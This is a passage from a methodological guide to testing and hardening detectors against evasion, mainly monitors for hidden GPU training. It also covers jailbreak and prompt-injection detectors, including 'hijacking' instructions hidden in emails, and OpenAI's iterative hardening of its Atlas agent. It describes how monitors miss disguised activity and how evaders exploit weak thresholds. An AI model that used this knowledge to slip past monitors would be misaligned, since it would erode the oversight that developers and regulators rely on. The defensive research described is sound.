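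A developer can measure this effect by running the fold twice, once with all the features and once with only those that existed before anyone saw the held-out family. The developer could also have a separate team build one last family and keep it secret until the detector is final.

### Which other strategies were in the training data?

Rahman and Tajdari give two descriptions of the training data for each fold. In their protocol, the classifier trains on every other evasion strategy. In the appendix paragraph that introduces their catalogue of strategies, it trains on other strategies from the same round and earlier rounds. These are equivalent for round 5, the last round, but the scores for rounds 1 to 4 mean different things depending on which description is correct.

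When the classifier trains on every other strategy, the score for a round 1 family shows how well the final detector would perform if that one strategy were missing from its training data. This is useful to somebody deploying the detector now. However, later families sometimes build on earlier ones. Round 3 introduced training diluted with inference, and round 4 spread the same method over several GPUs, so the round 3 family is less novel to a classifier trained on the round 4 version.

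If the classifier trained only on the held-out family's round and earlier rounds, the score measures how well the defenders of that time would have done. Round 1 had three families, so each of its scores would come from a classifier trained on only two others. A low score might then reflect the small number of training families, and the final detector could do much better.

Even this version trains on the other families from the same round, which the designers built to evade the same detector. A stricter test of foresight uses the detector as it stood before the round began. In round 3, that detector caught 48% to 57% of the new disguises, while the held-out scores for the same two families are 87% and 100%. Between the two tests, the classifier gained new features and trained on the other round 3 family, and it was no longer the detector that the evasions had targeted. A developer should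 run both versions and report which scores came from which.

### The 20 held-out scores

The table lists Rahman and Tajdari's families from hardest to easiest. "Before hardening" is the detection rate of a classifier trained on no disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari did not run the white-box attacks against that classifier. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In online learning, a model keeps training while it answers requests. Gradient accumulation combines several batches of data into one update.

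| Family | Round | Variants | Before hardening (%) | Held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, LoRA | 5 | 3 | – | 42.6 |
| Low utilisation | 1 | 1 | 11 | 59.1 |
| Feedback control of utilisation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 80.4 |
| Training diluted with inference | 3 | 4 | 52–60 | 87.3 |
| White-box, whole model | 5 | 8 | – | 87.4 |
| Varying utilisation | 1 | 1 | 6 | 93.9 |
| Idle padding, combined with other disguises | 4 | 11 | 19–100 | 97.6 |
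| Minimal memory | 2 | 1 | 18 | 98.2 |
| Slowed clock | 2 | 1 | 36 | 98.2 |
| Mimicry of other workloads | 2 | 2 | 18–27 | 99.1 |
| Diluted training, several GPUs | 4 | 2 | 87–94 | 99.6 |
| Disrupted timing | 1 | 1 | 96 | 100 |
| Interleaving with other work | 2 | 2 | 34–36 | 100 |
| Random variation | 2 | 1 | 91 | 100 |
| Online learning | 3 | 1 | 57 | 100 |
| Minimal memory, combined with other disguises | 4 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
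| Gradient accumulation | 4 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Online learning, several GPUs | 4 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Online learning with gradient accumulation, several GPUs | 4 | 2 | 99–100 | 100 |
| Diluted and staggered training, several GPUs | 4 | 1 | 72 | 100 |

Fourteen families score above 97% and five score below 90%. The scores are lopsided, so no single number describes them well.

A high score on a held-out family is better evidence of generalization when the unhardened classifier missed most of that family. It already caught at least 99% of four families from round 4, so a score of 100% on those doesn't show that the detector learned anything general from other evasions. The results for interleaving and feedback control are more informative. Without training on any examples of the held-out family, detection rose from about 35% to 100% for interleaving and from zero to 80.4% for feedback control.

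A family's mean can also be high when one of its variants scores poorly. The 97.6% for idle padding covers 11 variants. If ten of them scored 100%, the eleventh would have scored 73.6%. Rahman and Tajdari address this by marking each family's lowest and highest variant scores on a bar chart. Ten of the families have only one variant, so the chart can't show how their scores depend on the details of the disguise.

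### Which average answers which question

Rahman and Tajdari report a mean of 95.2% for the 18 families that aren't white-box attacks and 92.2% for all 20. They also report that the 14 single-GPU families that aren't white-box attacks evaded detection 6.2% of the time on average. The other figures here are calculated from their table.

| Summary | Detection rate (%) | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
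| Mean of all 20 families | 92.2 | How often is an evader caught who picks a family at random? |
| Mean of 18 families, no white-box | 95.2 | The same, for an evader who has not seen inside the detector |
| Mean of 51 variants | 91.7 | How often is an evader caught who picks a variant at random? |
| Mean of 14 single-GPU families, no white-box | 93.8 | How well does the detector do when training stays on one GPU? |
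| Mean of 16 single-GPU families, with white-box | 90.2 | The same, if the evader may also have seen inside the detector |
| Median of all 20 families | 99.4 | How does the detector do on a middling family? |
| Lowest of 18 families, no white-box | 59.1 | How often is an evader caught who finds the best disguise without seeing inside the detector? |
| Lowest of all 20 families | 42.6 | How often is an evader caught who uses the best disguise in the catalogue? |

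The four multi-GPU families average 99.9% and raise the overall mean. Rahman and Tajdari consider them the most relevant to governance, because large training runs need many GPUs. A regulator worried about large runs should look at those four rows separately, but they only cover machines with up to eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier training run would use.

Weighting all 51 variants equally gives idle padding 11/51 of the total weight and low utilisation 1/51. This would make sense if evaders were likely to use the variants in those proportions, but the proportions reflect how many versions the researchers decided to build. Weighting the families equally has a similar weakness, since it depends on how the researchers grouped the variants into families.

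Any mean also depends on how many easily detected families are in the catalogue. If Rahman and Tajdari had added ten more families that the detector always caught, the mean would have risen from 92.2% to 94.8% with no change in the detector. The lowest score would have stayed the same. But the lowest score has the opposite bias, because adding families can lower it but never raise it, so a team that searches hard for evasions will report a worse figure than a team that doesn't. It is also based on very little data, in this case three variants of one attack.

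For security, the lowest score usually matters more than the mean, because evaders don't pick their methods at random. But they may not know which method works best, or it may be too expensive to use. The median is the least useful of these figures for a defender, because it would still be 99.4% if the detector missed every example of the five hardest families. None of these summaries is an estimate for a family outside the catalogue. Such an estimate would need a confidence interval over families.

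### When the evader can try everything

The lowest score still applies only to an evader who picks one strategy and sticks to it. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) describes a stricter rule from an earlier framework, MEAD, for testing detectors of images altered to fool an image classifier. The tester attacks each image with several methods and gives the detector credit only if it flags every altered version.

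Suppose the tester attacks 100 images with two methods, and the detector catches 90 of the altered images from each. If it misses the same ten images both times, it scores 90%. If it misses a different ten each time, it scores 80%. The score can't exceed the lowest score for any single method, and it can be much lower when there are many methods and the detector misses different images under each. In the running case, this rule would give at most 42.6%, or at most 59.1% without the white-box attacks. The published averages aren't enough to calculate how far below those limits the true figure would be, because that depends on whether the same training jobs evade detection under different methods.

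The rule suits an attacker who can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed, such as someone sending altered images to a website that never blocks accounts. It is too harsh for hidden training if every attempt uses expensive computing time and a single flag triggers an inspection. But an evader with a copy of the detector can test disguises in private and then use whichever one worked.

Granese and colleagues use the worst case to build a detector as well as to judge one. They start with several existing detectors, each trained on one attack method, and look for the combined prediction *q* that solves

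minimise over *q*: the maximum over *k* of the average of −log *q*, where the average is taken as if detector *k* were right

The term −log *q* is a penalty that grows as the combined detector gives less probability to the right answer. Because the original problem is hard to compute, the method solves a closely related one, whose solution is a weighted average of the individual detectors' probabilities, with the weights recalculated for each input. This average is optimal only if at least one of the detectors works against each method the attacker might use. Holding out a strategy family deliberately breaks that condition, so the combined detector needs a leave-one-strategy-out test like any other detector.

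### Is the family new to the detector, or just hard?

A detector might miss a held-out family because it has never trained on anything similar, or because the disguise leaves very little to detect. More varied training data could help in the first case. If the disguise leaves no trace in the existing measurements, the detector needs new measurements.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned their comparison with directly trained models into a score for image classifiers, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), which divides one accuracy by the other. For an attack *A*, tested at six strengths:

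UAR(*A*) = 100 × [Acc(*A*, ε₁) + … + Acc(*A*, ε₆)] ÷ [ATA(*A*, ε₁) + … + ATA(*A*, ε₆)]

Here Acc(*A*, ε) is the accuracy of the model being tested when the attack has strength ε. ATA(*A*, ε), the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy at that strength among models trained against *A*. Suppose a model scores 80, 70, 50, 30, 15 and 5% at the six strengths, while models trained against *A* score 85, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40%. The sums are 250 and 385, so the UAR is 65, which means the model's total accuracy across the six strengths is about two thirds of what direct training would provide.

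Testing at six strengths guards against a misleading result from a single strength. One classifier that Kang and colleagues hardened against small pixel changes also seemed to resist an attack that warps the image, but only when the warping was slight. The running case has similar ranges for diluted training, which has four levels of dilution, and for idle padding, which varies the share of idle time from 0% to 95%. The families with a single variant have no such range.

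Across six attacks missing from training, an ordinary image classifier averaged a UAR of 14.0. The best of the models that Kang and colleagues hardened against one of two standard attacks averaged 50.7, roughly half of what direct training on each attack would have achieved. The large remaining gap is due only to the model not having trained on those attacks.

The same calculation works for a detector if the developer replaces accuracy with the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The developer needs one extra detector for each family, trained with some of that family's runs and tested on others.

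In Rahman and Tajdari's results, the hardened classifier caught 100% of every family once it had trained on that family. Dividing by 100% leaves the adjusted score for white-box LoRA at 42.6. Taken at face value, this means the existing readings are enough to detect the family, and the score is low because the classifier had not trained on it. But a random forest with deep trees can reproduce nearly all the labels it was trained on, so the 100% supports this conclusion only if it was measured on runs absent from the training data.

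### False alarms and rare targets

In each fold, Rahman and Tajdari test only on the held-out family. Every test example is a target, so the only possible error is a miss. A classifier that labelled everything as training would score 100% in all 20 rows. The scores in their table, which they sometimes call accuracies, are therefore detection rates and don't measure false alarms.

The study reports a false positive rate of 3.06% only for the general test, which used different classifiers. Each fold trains its own classifier on slightly different data, so the boundary between training and inference may differ from fold to fold. If one fold's classifier detects 95% of its held-out family with a 3% false positive rate, and another's detects 97% with a 12% rate, the second isn't clearly better. This is why the procedure above sets aside benign runs for testing in every fold.

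As with the spam filter, a small false positive rate can still mean mostly false alarms when targets are rare. *Precision*, the share of flagged examples that are targets, is the figure that matters to an inspector. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39%, but 867 of their 1,404 runs, or 62%, are training. A cloud company looking for secret training would expect it to make up a much smaller share of runs.

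If 1% of 10,000 windows are training, a detector with the study's detection rate of 98.9% flags about 99 of the 100 training windows. It also flags 3.06% of the 9,900 benign windows, or about 303, so its precision is 99 out of 402, or about 25%. If the evader uses the hardest family, which the detector catches 42.6% of the time, the detector flags about 43 training windows and the same 303 benign ones, and precision falls to about 12%.

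| Share of windows that are training | Precision at 98.9% detection | Precision at 42.6% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 93% |
| 10% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 25% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% |

These figures are calculated and assume a constant false positive rate of 3.06%. The share of training windows affects precision more than the choice of disguise. If training windows make up 1% of the total, then even with a detection rate of 98.9%, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1% for half its flags to be correct, and about 0.1% for 90% to be correct.

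A real monitor could wait to send an inspector until a large share of a job's windows had been flagged. This would help most if false alarms were scattered at random, because few benign jobs would collect enough of them to trigger an inspection. But if the false alarms came from a few kinds of inference that always look like training, customers running those workloads would be flagged repeatedly. The developer can check which is happening by counting false alarms per job as well as per window.

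### Thresholds that fail on new data

A detector's false positive rate depends on its threshold and on the benign activity it is tested on. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for five jailbreak detectors on Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to prompts that real users had typed. The false positive rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. In a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% target.

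Some of the excess could be chance, because the thresholds were based on only 200 prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could plausibly explain a false positive rate of up to about 9%, and most combinations were above that. Thresholds based on 200 prompts from real users gave a lower false positive rate, so the source of the prompts mattered.

A threshold that is too low also makes the detector look better at catching attacks. With Llama-2 and the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average across the twelve families. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold using real users' prompts, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and average detection to 57.0%. A held-out detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the benign examples resemble those the detector will meet in use.

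A threshold set correctly for benign activity can still work badly for a particular family. On SAA prompts with Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of them. With Llama-3, its AUC was 0.918 and it caught 0.2%. A detector can have a high AUC and a low detection rate because AUC covers all thresholds, while the detection rate depends on one. Suppose every prompt in a family scores higher than 94% of benign prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUC is then 0.94, but the detector catches none of the family at a false positive rate of 5% and all of it at 7%.

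The same pattern appeared beyond SAA and MTK. Of 16 pairings of a language model with a detector that uses its internal signals, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 1%, none of these detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the highest average AUC was 0.962. These failures occurred on published jailbreaks, which the researchers did not adapt to the detectors.

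*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a similar test on prompt injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct attacks and ordinary questions, then kept it fixed for other types of attack. One type, which Biswas calls hijacking, hides an instruction in an email or table to change the form of the model's answer, such as by making it reply in emoji.

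Two of the detectors failed on hijacking for different reasons. One was a general-purpose language model that Biswas asked to judge whether each input contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the attacks, but its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. Its threshold was stricter than necessary, and resetting it on ordinary documents would probably have recovered some of the missed attacks. The other, a released detector called ProtectAI-v2, missed 69.3% of the attacks, flagged 39.7% of harmless documents and had an AUC of 0.424, which is worse than guessing. No threshold would make it useful on that data. It also missed 54.8% of the direct attacks, so the change of attack type explains only part of its failure.

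Biswas emphasises that the released detectors assigned an average confidence of at least 99% to their judgement that the attacks they missed were harmless. Their thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028, make this less surprising, because any attack they missed must have received an estimated probability of being harmful below 2.8%. The result is a reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that confidence was unusually high for the misses on new attacks.

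In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran a leave-one-attack-out test that isolates the effect of the threshold almost completely. Their detector looks for a lasting rise in a language model's uncertainty about the next word, which can reveal where an optimised attack string begins. It needs no training, so the threshold is the main thing it takes from the attack data. They tuned the threshold on all but one attack family and tested it on the remaining one. The AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the F1 score was only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 in ordinary cross-validation.

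This drop is hard to interpret because F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, depends on the ratio of attacks to benign prompts. Cross-validation used equal numbers of each, while each held-out family had 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 benign prompts. A detector that catches 85% of attacks with a false positive rate of 20% has an F1 of 0.83 with equal numbers, but 0.59 with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. Much of the fall that Alshaalan and Rodrigues report could therefore come from the change in ratio. Reporting the detection rate and false positive rate for each fold would have avoided the problem, since neither depends on the ratio.

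A developer who records the AUC for each fold as well can usually work out why a family scored badly:

| False positive rate on benign test runs | AUC | Likely problem | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below target | High | The threshold is too strict for this benign activity | Reset it on local benign examples |
| On target | High | The family scores just below the threshold | Accept more false alarms, or improve the detector |
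| On target | Near 0.5 | The detector can't separate the family from benign activity | New measurements, or more varied training data |
| Well above target | Any | The benign test runs differ from those used to set the threshold | Reset the threshold before reading the detection rate |

Resetting the threshold with new benign examples is legitimate, because an operator can collect them before any new attack appears. Resetting it with the held-out family's scores can help with diagnosis, but the resulting detection rate doesn't belong in the table of results.

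## Hardening the detector in rounds

A leave-one-strategy-out test shows which evasion strategies a detector would probably miss if they were new. Hardening makes the detector better at catching strategies that have already been found. Because evaders can respond to a hardened detector, a careful developer works in several rounds, each time devising new evasions and then hardening the detector against them.

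### The loop

```
train detector D on benign examples and undisguised targets
archive = empty
repeat:
    design evasions against D
    keep those that still achieve the evader's purpose
    record what share of them D catches
    add them to the archive, some for training and some for testing
    retrain D on the original data and the archive's training part,
        adding or removing features if necessary
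    reset the threshold on benign examples
    test D on other benign examples, on undisguised targets
        and on the archived test evasions from every round
until the stopping rule applies
```

The developer has to verify the evasions because some would not work in practice. Without this check, the developer may harden the detector against traffic that nobody can send. Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, studied a detector that looks for infected computers communicating with an attacker's server. In one test, they lengthened the malicious connections. 35.5% of the connections evaded the detector when they changed only the duration value it received, but 26.1% did when they altered the recorded packets to match, probably because the new timing also changed other features.

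New measurements can reveal an evasion that the existing ones miss. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop connected to a smart plug, and compared the power drawn at the wall with the power reported by the GPU. The difference was 68–80 W for undisguised AI and scientific work, but 180–230 W for four of the evasion strategies, which kept the CPU busy and so used power that the GPU's readings don't include. Removing features can also help. In the version of the detector they propose to deploy, the stage that separates training from inference ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so an evader gains little at that stage by imitating the levels typical of inference.

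Benign data needs attention in every round, because ordinary activity changes too. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on network traffic from one year of Locked Shields, a large cyberdefence exercise, and tested them on traffic from another year. Accuracy fell and false positives rose. Resetting the threshold each round keeps the false positive rate roughly constant, so the detection rates of successive detectors can be compared.

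### The objective behind the loop

The loop is a rough, slow version of adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is an example, *y* is its correct label and θ represents the classifier's adjustable parameters. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from the set *S* of changes that the threat model allows. *L* is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers, and E is the average over all examples. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the classifier most wrong. In the outer part, the defender looks for the parameters that keep the average loss low despite these changes.

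If the result is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the classifier. That guarantee covers only the changes in *S*, and it depends on finding the worst one. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter each pixel of an image by a small amount. Their attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. This suggests that other attacks of the same kind would not find much worse changes.

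Researchers can't search the possible disguises for GPU training in this way, because they have to program and run each one. A round therefore uses the best evasions the team managed to build in place of the true worst case, which may be much worse. A round's evasions also stay fixed while the developer retrains the detector, whereas adversarial training makes new attacks against the current model throughout training.

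### Four rounds against hidden training

In round 1, Rahman and Tajdari manipulated how busy the GPU appeared, then retrained the detector on the results. In round 2, they reduced memory use, slowed the clock and imitated other kinds of work, then retrained again. In round 3, they disguised training as inference, and added new features as well as retraining. In round 4, they combined disguises on one GPU and spread disguised training over several, then retrained with multi-GPU data.

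The table gives detection rates in percent. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result for that round's strategies.

| Round | Detector trained on no evasions | Previous round's detector | Hardened, strategy in training | Hardened, strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96 | – | 100 | 59–100 |
| 2 | 0–91 | 20–95 | 100 | 80–100 |
| 3 | 52–60 | 48–57 | 100 | 87–100 |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100 | 83–100 | 100 | 98–100 |
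| 4, several GPUs | 72–100 | 71–100 | 100 | 100 |

The results for the previous round's detector are the best guide to how well a detector handles a new evasion strategy. By round 3, the detector had trained on nine families, but it was no better at detecting training disguised as inference than a detector that had trained on none. The same was true of the hardest multi-GPU strategy in round 4. But on the single-GPU strategies in round 4, the lowest detection rate rose from 19% to 83%. Many of those strategies combined disguises from earlier rounds, so the detector had already trained on parts of them.

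This suggests that hardening helped most with new combinations of known disguises and least with new kinds of disguise. The evidence is thin, because a range gives only the extremes and each round contained few families. A fifth round, in which the evader could examine the detector's internals, belongs with the question of how resistance to one attack affects resistance to others.

The column of 100% scores is much less informative. Low utilisation and interleaving get the same score there, although when each was held out, the detector caught low utilisation only 59.1% of the time and interleaving every time. For a family with only one variant, every test run is another recording of the same disguised program. Like the held-out scores, the column doesn't measure false alarms. It is mainly useful as a check for faults, since a lower score would mean that the detector couldn't learn a strategy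 or had lost the ability to recognise it.

A detector can score well on the evasions it was hardened against and still fail on the next attack. After one round of hardening, one of Novo and Morla's detectors missed only 0.2% of the evasions it had been hardened against, but 99.5% of those they then made against it.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

Novo and Morla took 7,672 malicious encrypted connections from public recordings of malware, along with an equal number of normal ones. They described each connection with 86 features, such as its duration and the number of packets, and trained a neural network to separate the two classes. It missed 2.7% of the malicious connections and flagged 7.3% of the normal ones.

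For each feature, their attack calculates whether an increase or a decrease would increase the detector's error, then moves every feature by a fixed amount in the chosen direction. They ran five rounds of attack and retraining and let the attack change all 86 features. They acknowledge that a real attacker couldn't change them all, so the loop tests how a detector learns, not how well it would block functional malware.

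They repeated the experiment with three ways of choosing the training data. The first used normal traffic and only the latest evasions. From round 2 onwards, detectors trained this way missed at least 99.8% of unaltered malware, so an attacker could have evaded them by leaving the malware unaltered.

The second kept all the original data and added the latest round's evasions. The table gives the percentage of malicious connections that each detector missed, so lower is better. Bold marks the attack that Novo and Morla made against each detector.

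| Detector | Unaltered malware | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 | **95.0** | 92.1 | 100 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Round 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 | **90.2** | 2.9 | 0.1 | 32.5 |
| Round 2 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **59.7** | 0.1 | 78.6 |
| Round 3 | 2.9 | 85.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **8.9** | 32.1 |
| Round 4 | 4.2 | 25.4 | 59.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **32.9** |
| Round 5 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 55.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

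The round 3 detector, whose training data no longer included any evasions from the first attack, missed 85.4% of them. The round 1 and round 2 detectors had caught nearly all of them.

The third way kept the original data and the evasions from every round so far:

| Detector | Unaltered malware | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 | **95.0** | 99.5 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
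| Round 1 | 3.3 | 0.2 | **99.5** | 59.5 | 95.4 | 27.9 |
| Round 2 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **14.3** | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| Round 3 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.5** | 0.2 |
| Round 4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | **3.0** |
| Round 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The final detector missed at most 0.1% of any round's evasions. But it had trained on all five attacks, so this is the same kind of result as Rahman and Tajdari's 100%. The bold figures are better evidence because they measure each detector against an attack it hadn't trained on. They fell from 95.0% for the original detector to 3.0% for the round 4 detector. The table contains no attack made against the round 5 detector.

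The two tables aren't perfectly comparable, because each set of detectors was tested on attacks made against its own members. Still, keeping everything is clearly the safer choice when the developer has the storage for it. This is easy for hidden GPU training, since the study's 26,496 windows with 166 features each come to about 4.4 million numbers, which any laptop can store.

A defender monitoring a large network may not be able to keep every example or retrain the detector on all of them. In that case, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest mixing a small set of representative old examples, called a replay buffer, into later training. They illustrate the forgetting problem with a small generative model rather than a detector under attack, so their work doesn't show how large the buffer should be.

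### Forgetting, cycling and false convergence

A table of detectors against attacks can reveal several ways in which the loop goes wrong.

*Forgetting* means that a detector loses its resistance to an old attack. It shows up where the share missed is low for one detector and high for a later one, as in the attack 1 column of the first table. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause forgetting deliberately by using one kind of evasion for a long time, then suddenly switching to one the detector hasn't trained on recently.

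*Cycling* happens when forgetting lets an attacker reuse old attacks. Suppose a defender always trains on the original data and the latest attack. When the attacker brings back attack 1, the defender retrains on it and may lose resistance to attack 2, so the attacker switches to that, and neither side makes lasting progress. The warning sign is a table in which every detector is weak against some attack, but which attack changes between rounds. In the first table, the round 3 detector was weak against attack 1, and the next two were weak against attack 2. Novo and Morla's attacker always made new evasions rather than reusing old ones, so their table shows only that cycling was possible.

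*False convergence* is harder to spot. Each new attack does worse than the last because the attacks have become weaker, while the detector remains easy to evade in other ways. The bold figures fall towards zero, as they would if the detector had become strong.

This is a known problem with one-step attacks like Novo and Morla's. Such an attack follows the slope of the loss at the original example as if the slope stayed the same further away. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that training against one-step attacks can bend the loss sharply around each example, making the slope a poor guide. The classifier then does well in training even though more damaging changes still exist. By their measure, a one-step attack on an ordinary image classifier achieved 19% of the loss that a stronger, multi-step attack did, but only 7% on a classifier that had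 been trained against the one-step attack.

To detect false convergence, the developer needs to add columns for attacks from outside the loop. The hardened classifier got 26.6% of the images wrong when Tramèr and colleagues aimed the one-step attack directly at it, and 36.3% wrong when they used images altered to fool a different, unhardened classifier. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the lower error rate under the direct attack was a sign that this attack was weak. Mądry and colleagues also found that training against a one-step attack gave no resistance to their multi-step attack when the attacker could make large changes.

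Novo and Morla didn't test their hardened detectors with a stronger attack, so the fall from 95.0% to 3.0% may reflect a weaker attacker. The second table provides slight evidence of this, since attack 5 fooled even the original detector only 65.9% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the earlier attacks. But evasions made for one detector often work less well on another, so this isn't conclusive.

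An attacker can also fail against a bad detector. In an experiment by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, an attacking program and a defending program learned at the same time. The attacker soon fooled the defender reliably, then abruptly lost almost all its ability to do so. The defender earned 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each mistake, and its average reward then settled at about 0.4, so it was classifying only about 40% of examples correctly. The researchers could not explain why it settled there.

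Tramèr and colleagues suggest either using a stronger attack in training or adding evasions made against other, fixed classifiers. The classifier in training can't weaken those evasions by changing its own loss. When people run the loop, the equivalent is to bring in a second team with its own detector, since a team that has run out of ideas will also find fewer evasions each round, even if the detector hasn't improved. Retraining an automated attacker from scratch is another check.

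### The cost on ordinary data

Hardening can make a detector less accurate on ordinary inputs. A good disguise makes target activity resemble benign activity, so a detector trained to flag disguised activity may also start to flag similar benign activity. Mądry and colleagues' image classifier was 95.2% accurate on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% accurate after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version was 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack. The loss of accuracy also depends on the model's size. When they trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks assigned every image to the same class.

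In Novo and Morla's experiment with all the data kept, the detector's miss rate on unaltered malware rose from 2.7% to 8.3% in round 3, then fell to 3.1% in round 4. The miss rate therefore doesn't necessarily rise steadily, and a developer who checks it only at the end could overlook a bad version that was in use for months.

For a GPU monitor, the developer could set a maximum false positive rate before round 1 and hold every later detector to it. Any harm from hardening would then show up as a lower detection rate on undisguised training or earlier evasions. If those rates fell too far, the developer would need better features or a different kind of model, because more examples of the same evasions would be unlikely to help.

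### Hardening with human attackers

Developers were hardening classifiers in rounds well before the GPU study. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used people as the attackers. Their system wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier blocked any sentence in which a character was injured. The task stood in for settings in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

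Contractors began by writing injurious passages that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the second round, a language model paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still evaded the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and proposed replacements. Human labellers checked whether the new passages described injuries. After every round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on all the data so far. For their comparison of classifiers, they removed one ordinary passage for every evasion they added, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement.

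They measured progress by how long contractors needed to find one evasion:

| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

This measure is useful because it shows how much effort an attacker needs to beat the detector. By this measure, the hardened classifier was still easy to beat, since half an hour is a small obstacle for a determined attacker. The times also apply only to these contractors. Researchers on the team used different methods and found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

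Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the evasions made against the others. Later classifiers missed fewer of them. Evasions made against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. In a table like Novo and Morla's, this would appear as a column with a high share missed in every row.

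Hardening did not clearly worsen performance on ordinary passages. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages and blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. That false positive rate was acceptable because the system could write another sentence, but it would be too high for a cloud company, which couldn't treat a quarter of its honest customers as suspects.

### When to stop

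One failed attack is weak evidence that hardening can stop, although stopping there is the simplest rule. Suppose Novo and Morla had planned to stop once a new attack got less than 10% of malicious connections past the detector. If they retrained each time on the original data plus only the latest evasions, they would have stopped at round 3, when 8.9% got past. But the round 3 detector missed 85.4% of the first attack, and the next attack got 32.9% past the round 4 detector.

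An attacker may also be able to do more than the test allowed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that one round of retraining was enough to stop an attack limited to five small changes. They doubted that this would last, because a real attacker would lose nothing by making larger changes.

A better rule would be to stop after several consecutive rounds in which attackers using different methods fail, the detector still resists earlier attacks, and the false positive rate stays within the limit. The developer could also stop when finding an evasion, or using it, costs more than the evader would gain. For example, the detector needs no further hardening against a disguise that makes a large training run unaffordable. A fixed number of rounds is reasonable for a research project, but it doesn't show that evasion has become difficult. Rahman and Tajdari stopped after five rounds and recommend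 more.

For a product in use, the loop may have no natural end. In December 2025, OpenAI described such a loop for the Atlas web browser's agent, which is a target for prompt injection because it can act on a user's behalf. An automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to improve from its own successes and failures, had found a new class of injection, and OpenAI responded with a hardened model and stronger safeguards around it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and relies on responding quickly to new attacks.

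The Atlas model is trained to ignore injected instructions, not just flag them, so it isn't purely a detector, but the same questions about old data apply. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains new versions against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. This focuses training on the model's weaknesses, but it also carries the risk seen in Novo and Morla's first table unless the developer keeps the older attacks in the training data and tests every new version against them.

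## How hardening against one attack changes resistance to others

Hardening a detector against one evasion strategy can also change how well it detects others. A spam filter retrained on misspelled messages might get better at catching messages padded with innocent text, because both tricks distort the usual word counts. It might instead get worse at catching them if retraining taught it to rely on a feature that padding alters. This change, called transfer, matters because an evader can choose any strategy, including those the developer wasn't working on.

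### Measuring transfer

Transfer is a difference between two detection rates:

transfer from A to B = detection rate on B after hardening against A − detection rate on B before

If the filter caught 40% of padded messages before the developer hardened it against misspelling and 65% afterwards, the transfer is +25 percentage points.

The two rates are comparable only if they come from the same examples of B and the same false positive rate.

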